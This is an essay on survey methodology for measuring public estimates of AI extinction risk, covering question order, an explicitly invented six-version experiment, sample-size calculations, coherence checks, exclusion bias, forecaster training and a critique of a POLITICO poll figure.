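A pollster who wants people's views before anyone has influenced them should ask about extinction before any other item on AI, especially questions about regulation or lists of harms. An unprompted question about the causes of extinction has to come even earlier, before respondents see AI named, and an online survey should stop them from going back to change their answer. But respondents who have just listed three causes of extinction will have nuclear war or climate change in mind when they reach the question about AI. To check whether this affects their answers, the pollster can give the unprompted question to a random half of the sample and compare how the two halves answer the question about AI.

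To learn what people think after considering the subject, a pollster should ask the question after they have read the information, publish that text with the result, and ask a comparison group that hasn't read it. Asking the same people before and after, as at Harvard, shows who changed their minds, but it also encourages them to remember their first answer or guess what the researchers hope to find.

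When surveys repeat a question over time, keeping it in the same position matters as much as keeping the same wording. New items about AI should go after the repeated question, even if they would fit more naturally before it. If the position has to change, one survey should put the question in the old position for a random half of the sample and in the new position for the other half, so that readers can separate the effect of the move from a change in opinion.

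Pollsters can spread interviews out to help detect the effect of news on answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center divided its summer survey into two samples of about 650 people, one interviewed in the second half of June and the other between 7 and 19 July. If something dramatic had happened in between, comparing the samples would have shown any effect larger than about seven percentage points. A poll conducted over three days in the middle of a scare doesn't allow this comparison, so reports should give its dates next to its headline figure.

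## Testing a question and checking the answers

Even a careful pollster can't tell from one set of answers how much her choice of event, scenario, scale and question position influenced them. To find out, she has to give different versions of the question to similar groups of people.

### An invented study with six versions

The following study and its results are invented. A researcher wants to know how much the description and the scale change non-specialists' estimates. Everyone in her survey estimates the probability of the same event, human extinction caused by AI, by any route, by 31 December 2100.

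A third of the respondents see only this question. Another third first read a list of ways AI might cause extinction: by helping someone make a deadly virus, by setting off a nuclear war, by making the food supply collapse, or in some other way. The rest first read a 150-word story in which an AI system escapes its makers' control and releases a virus. They too estimate the probability of extinction by any route, not the probability of the story. Half of each group answers in percentages and half in the form "1 in X", and everyone can also choose "It cannot happen" or "I don't know".

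Comparing the list with the bare question isolates the effect of naming paths, which support theory predicts will usually raise estimates. Comparing the story with the bare question tests whether reading about one path at length makes people dismiss the whole risk. Comparing the two scales within one description isolates the effect of the response format. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up survey couldn't isolate that effect because it changed more than the format.

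The comparison between the list and the story is harder to interpret because the texts differ in length, detail and number of paths. It can show which one produces higher estimates but not why. The story also makes people spend an extra minute thinking about AI. A seventh group could read 150 words about how companies train AI systems, which would show whether any text about AI has the same effect.

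### Before the survey goes out

The researcher starts by interviewing about a dozen people who say aloud what they are thinking as they read and answer. If someone says "well, it would really be people doing it," the question needs a clearer definition of the cause. Careful preparation can still miss such misreadings. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer questions about AI roughly once a month. Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI in school classrooms because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways, despite extensive vetting.

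Researchers can also misread their own question. The same panel predicted what percentage of its expert members would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. The experts' average answer was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a person who considers rapid progress impossible might still expect a quarter of the experts to choose it. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* credited the forum user titotal with a full analysis of the error and thanked the institute for revising its report. Before publishing, the researcher should check that her headline matches the question she asked.

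A pilot with 100 people then shows whether the software works and how long each version takes. It also shows roughly how many people give high estimates, which she needs to choose her sample size. She shouldn't use the pilot to pick the wording that gives the most striking result.

Next she preregisters the study, which means publishing her plan before she collects the data. The plan states her main comparison, the number of respondents, whom she will exclude and how she will treat zeros. Without a plan, she could search all 15 pairs of versions for a difference. If the versions had no effect and the 15 tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The actual chance is somewhat lower because the pairs share groups.

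A stricter significance threshold reduces the risk of false positives when a study runs many tests. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, surveyed 2,000 Americans to test whether they associated ten technologies more strongly with some of the words "AI", "automation", "machine learning" and "robotics" than with others. Because it ran ten tests, it required a p-value below 0.005 in each, instead of the usual 0.05.

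### Inattention and "don't know"

Researchers also need to know which respondents were paying attention. GovAI judged this by how long people took to finish, with a median of 13 minutes. In its regression, people who finished in eight minutes ticked about 1.4 fewer technologies than those who took 13, while taking longer than 13 made almost no difference. Haste was evidently the problem, and some respondents asked about "robotics" didn't even tick the items with "robots" in their names.

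However, speed alone can mislead. Murphy and colleagues excluded people only if they averaged both under 15 minutes per survey and fewer than ten words per forecast explanation. Some experts had been quick because they skipped questions on which they had inside information. The rule removed 35 members of the public, or 2.5%.

Any rule for excluding respondents can change an experiment's result. From data on more than 11,000 respondents, Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023) concluded that attentiveness and experience, among other traits, alter how strongly many behavioural interventions work, so the measured effect depends on who is in the sample. Researchers should put the attention check before the software assigns people to versions. If the check comes afterwards, more of the people given the long story may get bored and fail it, and the remaining groups will no longer be alike.

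Respondents who choose "I don't know" get a follow-up question:

> Do you have no idea at all, or could you say whether the chance is above or below 1 in 100?

Some of them will be able to answer this, and the researcher reports the rest separately. The follow-up also gives people who are unsure an alternative to writing 50%.

She then compares the share of "don't know" answers between versions. If many more people answer "don't know" to one version, a difference in the remaining answers could come from who gave an opinion rather than from the wording. GovAI made this comparison in an experiment on whether "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" should be carefully managed. The shares were 11.4%, 13.3% and 9.6%, differences that chance could easily produce. The choice of term also had no detectable effect on agreement.

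### How many people the study needs

Both scales let the researcher count how many people put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Suppose she expects 20% to do so with the bare question and wants to be able to detect a rise to 25% with the list. She tests at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none. She also wants 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of people she needs in each version is

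n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level, 0.84 from the 80% power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. With 0.20 and 0.25, this gives 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090. Six versions therefore need about 6,540 people.

This is enough for one main comparison, between the list and the bare question among people who answer in percentages. If she wanted three main comparisons and divided the 5% significance level between them, she would need about 1,460 people per version. If she expected a rise of only 2.5 points, she would need about 4,200, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample.

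Two choices interact when one changes the effect of the other, for example if the list raises estimates more when people answer in percentages than when they answer in odds. To measure an interaction, the researcher subtracts one difference from another, so the result contains the sampling error of four groups instead of two. Detecting a five-point interaction takes about 2,180 people per version. Interactions are also often smaller than the effects they modify. If the list raised the share by 5 points in percentages and 2.5 in odds, the interaction would be 2.5 points, and she would need about 8,700 people per version, or more than 52,000 in total, to detect it. Few surveys can afford that many, so most studies of this kind should not claim to have found or ruled out an interaction.

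### Why the mean can miss a large effect

Suppose the list makes half of the respondents raise their estimates from 0.1% to 1%, and the others don't change theirs. Although half of the estimates have increased tenfold, the mean rises by only 0.45 percentage points. If estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 1,090 is about 2.1 points, so the researcher will probably miss the effect.

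She can compare log-odds instead. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is about −6.9 for 0.1% and −4.6 for 1%. On this scale, the same change moves the group's average by about 1.15. Even if the log-odds had a standard deviation of 4, the margin of error would be 0.34, so she would detect the effect easily. A move from 1% to 2% is also a much larger change in log-odds than a move from 50% to 51%, which suits a question about rare events.

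An answer of zero has no log-odds, so she has to replace it with a small number. The choice of number matters little if every version gets the same share of zeros. But if the story produces 7 percentage points more zeros than the bare question, replacing them with 0.0001% instead of 0.01% changes the difference between the groups by 0.32, almost as much as the margin of error. She should therefore specify the replacement in her plan and repeat the analysis with a different one.

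Medians avoid this problem as long as fewer than half of the answers are zero. She can report them with a rank test, which uses only the order of the answers and shows whether a random member of one group tends to give a higher estimate than a random member of the other. Murphy and colleagues used a rank test to compare experts with the public.

### Reading the invented results

| Version | Median estimate | Gave 10% or more | "It cannot happen" |
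|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, percentage | 2% | 20% | 14% |
| List, percentage | 4% | 25% | 11% |
| Story, percentage | 2% | 24% | 21% |
| Bare question, odds | 1 in 1,000 | 12% | 13% |
| List, odds | 1 in 500 | 15% | 10% |
| Story, odds | 1 in 1,000 | 14% | 20% |

In the main comparison, the list raised by five percentage points the share of people who gave 10% or more, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Among people who answered in odds, the rise was three points. The difference between the two effects (the interaction) is two points, with a margin of error of 4.5, so the researcher can't say whether the list matters more on one scale than on the other.

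In these results, naming paths doubled the median, while switching the answer scale from percentages to odds divided it by 20. If she had tested only descriptions, she would have missed the larger effect.

The story left the median at 2%, but among people who answered in percentages, it raised the share who called extinction impossible by seven percentage points and the share who gave 10% or more by four. It apparently led some readers to dismiss the risk and others to take it more seriously. A newspaper that looked only at the median might report that the story had no effect. The researcher hadn't named this comparison as her main one, so she should call it exploratory and repeat it with new respondents.

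### Four answers from the same person

After the main question, the researcher asks for three more probabilities, each on its own screen so that people don't simply adjust their answers to make them consistent. These examples are also invented.

| Respondent | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2050 | No extinction by 2100 | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
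| A | 5% | 2% | 1% | 95% | Yes |
| B | 3% | 8% | 2% | 97% | No: AI exceeds all causes together |
| C | 10% | 5% | 7% | 90% | No: 2050 exceeds 2100 |
| D | 20% | 10% | 5% | 95% | No: extinction and its negation add up to 115% |

Researchers have to check each person's answers, because medians can hide incoherent ones. If the median for AI is higher than the median for all causes, at least some people in the sample must have incoherently rated AI above all causes together. But the institute's public medians, 2% for AI and 5% for all causes, would be in the right order even if a large minority of the sample had answered like B.

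Murphy and colleagues report that their validation rules adjusted or excluded less than 1% of forecasts. The rules removed forecasts whose percentiles were out of order, such as a 25th percentile higher than the median, and raised forecasts that fell below a level AI had already reached. The survey software was designed to reject such forecasts on entry, so the rules had to correct only those it missed. The low figure therefore doesn't show that people rarely give incoherent answers.

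If the software rejects an answer without explanation, respondents learn to enter whatever it accepts. It is better to show them the conflict ("You gave AI 8% and all causes together 3%. Would you like to change either?") and keep both the original and revised answers. A respondent might lower the AI estimate to 3% or raise the estimate for all causes to 8%, and may choose whichever takes fewer clicks. The main analysis should therefore use the original estimates, with the revised ones as a check.

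### The bias from dropping people

Deleting everyone who fails a coherence check can change the estimate. A person who answers zero to every question about extinction passes easily, while a person who gives high numbers has more opportunities to contradict herself. Suppose 80% of a sample answers coherently, with a mean estimate of 5%, and the other 20% answers incoherently, with a mean of 20%. The overall mean is 8%. Deleting the incoherent respondents lowers it to 5% without any change in people's views.

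Deleting people who give incoherent answers can create an effect in an experiment where there was none. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 people estimate 10% or more when given the bare question, and 200 out of another 1,000 do so after the story. The researcher deletes 100 incoherent respondents from the first group, 40 of whom gave high estimates, which leaves 160 out of 900, or 17.8%. The story confused more people, so she deletes 250 from the second group, 120 of whom gave high estimates, which leaves 80 out of 750, or 10.7%. The story now seems to have lowered the share of high estimates by about seven percentage points.

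The safest approach is to keep all respondents in the main analysis, publish a second analysis without the incoherent ones, and report their share for each version of the question. If both analyses point the same way, readers needn't worry about whether to exclude them. If they don't, the result depends on people whose answers are hard to interpret, and researchers should state this.

Selecting respondents by their skill as forecasters may make less difference. Murphy and colleagues compared their public sample's forecasts with the same people's accuracy in earlier studies. The correlations were weak, ranging from −0.2 to 0.27. Less accurate forecasters expected faster progress in areas such as drug discovery and self-driving taxis, and more accurate ones expected more investment in AI and more use of AI companions. None of these questions was about extinction, so the result is only weak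 evidence about estimates of that risk.

### Training

If non-specialists make up their estimates on the spot, teaching them about probability might make those estimates less dependent on the wording. The best evidence on training comes from an experiment in a two-year forecasting tournament, described in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014). Participants forecast 199 political events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date. In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned them to no training, scenario training or probability training. Each training module took about 45 minutes.

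Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and keep the total probability of mutually exclusive outcomes from exceeding 100%. Probability training taught them to look for a set of similar past cases (a reference class), average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

Scenario training and probability training both improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more. The researchers used a version of the squared-error score that runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst. Among people working alone in the first year, forecasts made in a question's first week scored 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Probability training helped again in the second year, and people who worked in teams were more accurate than people who worked alone.

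These gains are modest but impressive for 45 minutes of teaching. They probably would not carry over to lay estimates of AI risk, though. Everyone in the tournament had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed about two hours of tests to get in, and 83% were men. The questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and many had obvious reference classes, such as how often prime ministers fall. Extinction has no reference class that people would agree on. Finally, Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy, and a person can become more accurate about elections while her estimate of AI risk still changes when the question is reworded.

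Nobody seems to know yet which lessons help most. In Barker, Karger and colleagues' *Forecasting Training Survey* (2025), participants predicted how much different training modules would improve accuracy. To test whether training steadies estimates of AI risk, the researcher could train a random half of her sample before showing the six versions, then check whether estimates differ less between versions in that half.

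### Reference risks and time to reflect

Reference risks change lay estimates, but there is little evidence that they make them more stable. Some respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey copied the lowest number on the list. Such copying can make respondents agree with one another even though their answers depend on which numbers were listed.

An experiment led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov is more promising, but very preliminary. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that some ways of asking had produced more accurate forecasts of rare events than others, but that the team had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people and he didn't know whether the result would hold up.

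Karger said in the same interview that nobody knows whether quick or considered answers to questions about rare events are better. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a study of 743 participants in the same tournament, found that people who deliberated longer and updated their forecasts more often were more accurate. But the researchers didn't assign people to deliberate, and those who chose to may have been better forecasters anyway.

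Months of discussion changed some estimates in the institute's 2022 tournament. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger warned that news during those months may have contributed. The halving among specialists suggests that an estimate a non-specialist types in ten seconds is unlikely to be final. To test whether more time to think makes estimates more stable, researchers could have a random half of respondents wait a day before answering, then ask everyone again a month later and check which half had changed less.

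### Asking the same people again

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is the best published source on how non-specialists behave over time. Murphy and colleagues invited about 2,600 people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier projects, then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people without degrees. About 1,400 members of the public took part. The researchers weighted the answers to match the American population by age, sex, ethnicity, income, education and party.

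Weighting can't make these people typical in every respect. They spent a median of 29 minutes on each survey, compared with the 10 to 15 minutes Pew aims for in its panel. They also read background information, explained their forecasts in writing and could win prizes for accuracy. Their answers show what fairly diligent non-specialists think after some help, which differs from a snap judgement and may be more useful.

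In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The answers range from level 5, a successful product such as a leading brand of windscreen wiper, to level 10, an event on the scale of the rise of humans. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the public's mean answer rose from 7.18 to 7.25, while the experts' rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39.

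The public's average forecast changed little over nine months of rapid progress in AI, but individual forecasts changed more than the averages suggest. Among participants who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than that and 11% lowered it by more than that. The institute gives these shares for participants as a whole, so they may not describe the public. One level is also a fifth of the scale's range, so a forecast could change substantially and still be within one level of the earlier one.

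The comparison also cannot show that belonging to a panel made anyone's answers more stable. The public's view may have been stable to begin with, or people who had once written down their reasons may have arrived at the same reasons again. To distinguish between these explanations, the institute could ask newcomers the repeated question at the same time and compare their answers with those of returning members.

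A long-running panel also loses people. In *Retention of participants recruited to a multi-year longitudinal study via Prolific*, a study of attitudes to vaccination, 254 of 331 participants (77%) took part again after about a year, and older people and women were more likely to return. If those who leave hold different views, the average will shift even if nobody changes their mind. Comparing only the people who answered both times prevents this shift, but the results then describe only the respondents most willing to return.

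### Questions to put to a published figure

Readers can apply much of this to a figure in a newspaper. It also helps to know what the same respondents said about other dangers, which people seldom ask. In the survey that GovAI published in 2019, Americans put the likelihood of harmful consequences from AI at 45% on average, which is less alarming beside their other answers. They gave natural disasters 69% and weapons of mass destruction 49%, and AI tied with synthetic biology for the lowest score of the 15 risks.

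The table applies this question and others to the most widely reported figure of September 2026, POLITICO's finding that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

| Question | Answer for POLITICO's 63% |
|---|---|
| What exactly happens, and by when? | Advanced AI destroys humanity "eventually". There is no date, and "destroys" may or may not allow for survivors. |
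| Did people give a probability? | No. They chose a level of risk in words, which each person interprets differently. |
| Which answers make up the figure? | All those from "moderate" up. Without "moderate", it is 37%. |
| What happened to people with no opinion? | They are in the remaining 37%, together with those who saw very little or no risk. |
| Who answered, and when? | 2,064 adults, online, on 13–15 September 2026, while warnings from AI companies' own staff were in the news. |
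| What came before the question? | Readers need the full questionnaire to find out. |
| Did anyone test another wording? | People in six countries answered the same question, which compares countries but not wordings. |
| What did the same people say about other risks? | A matching question about nuclear war would show whether AI stands out. |

The poll supports the narrower headline that, in a week of alarming news, 37% of American adults said there was at least a significant risk that AI would eventually destroy humanity, but not a headline that gives the public's estimate of the probability of extinction.
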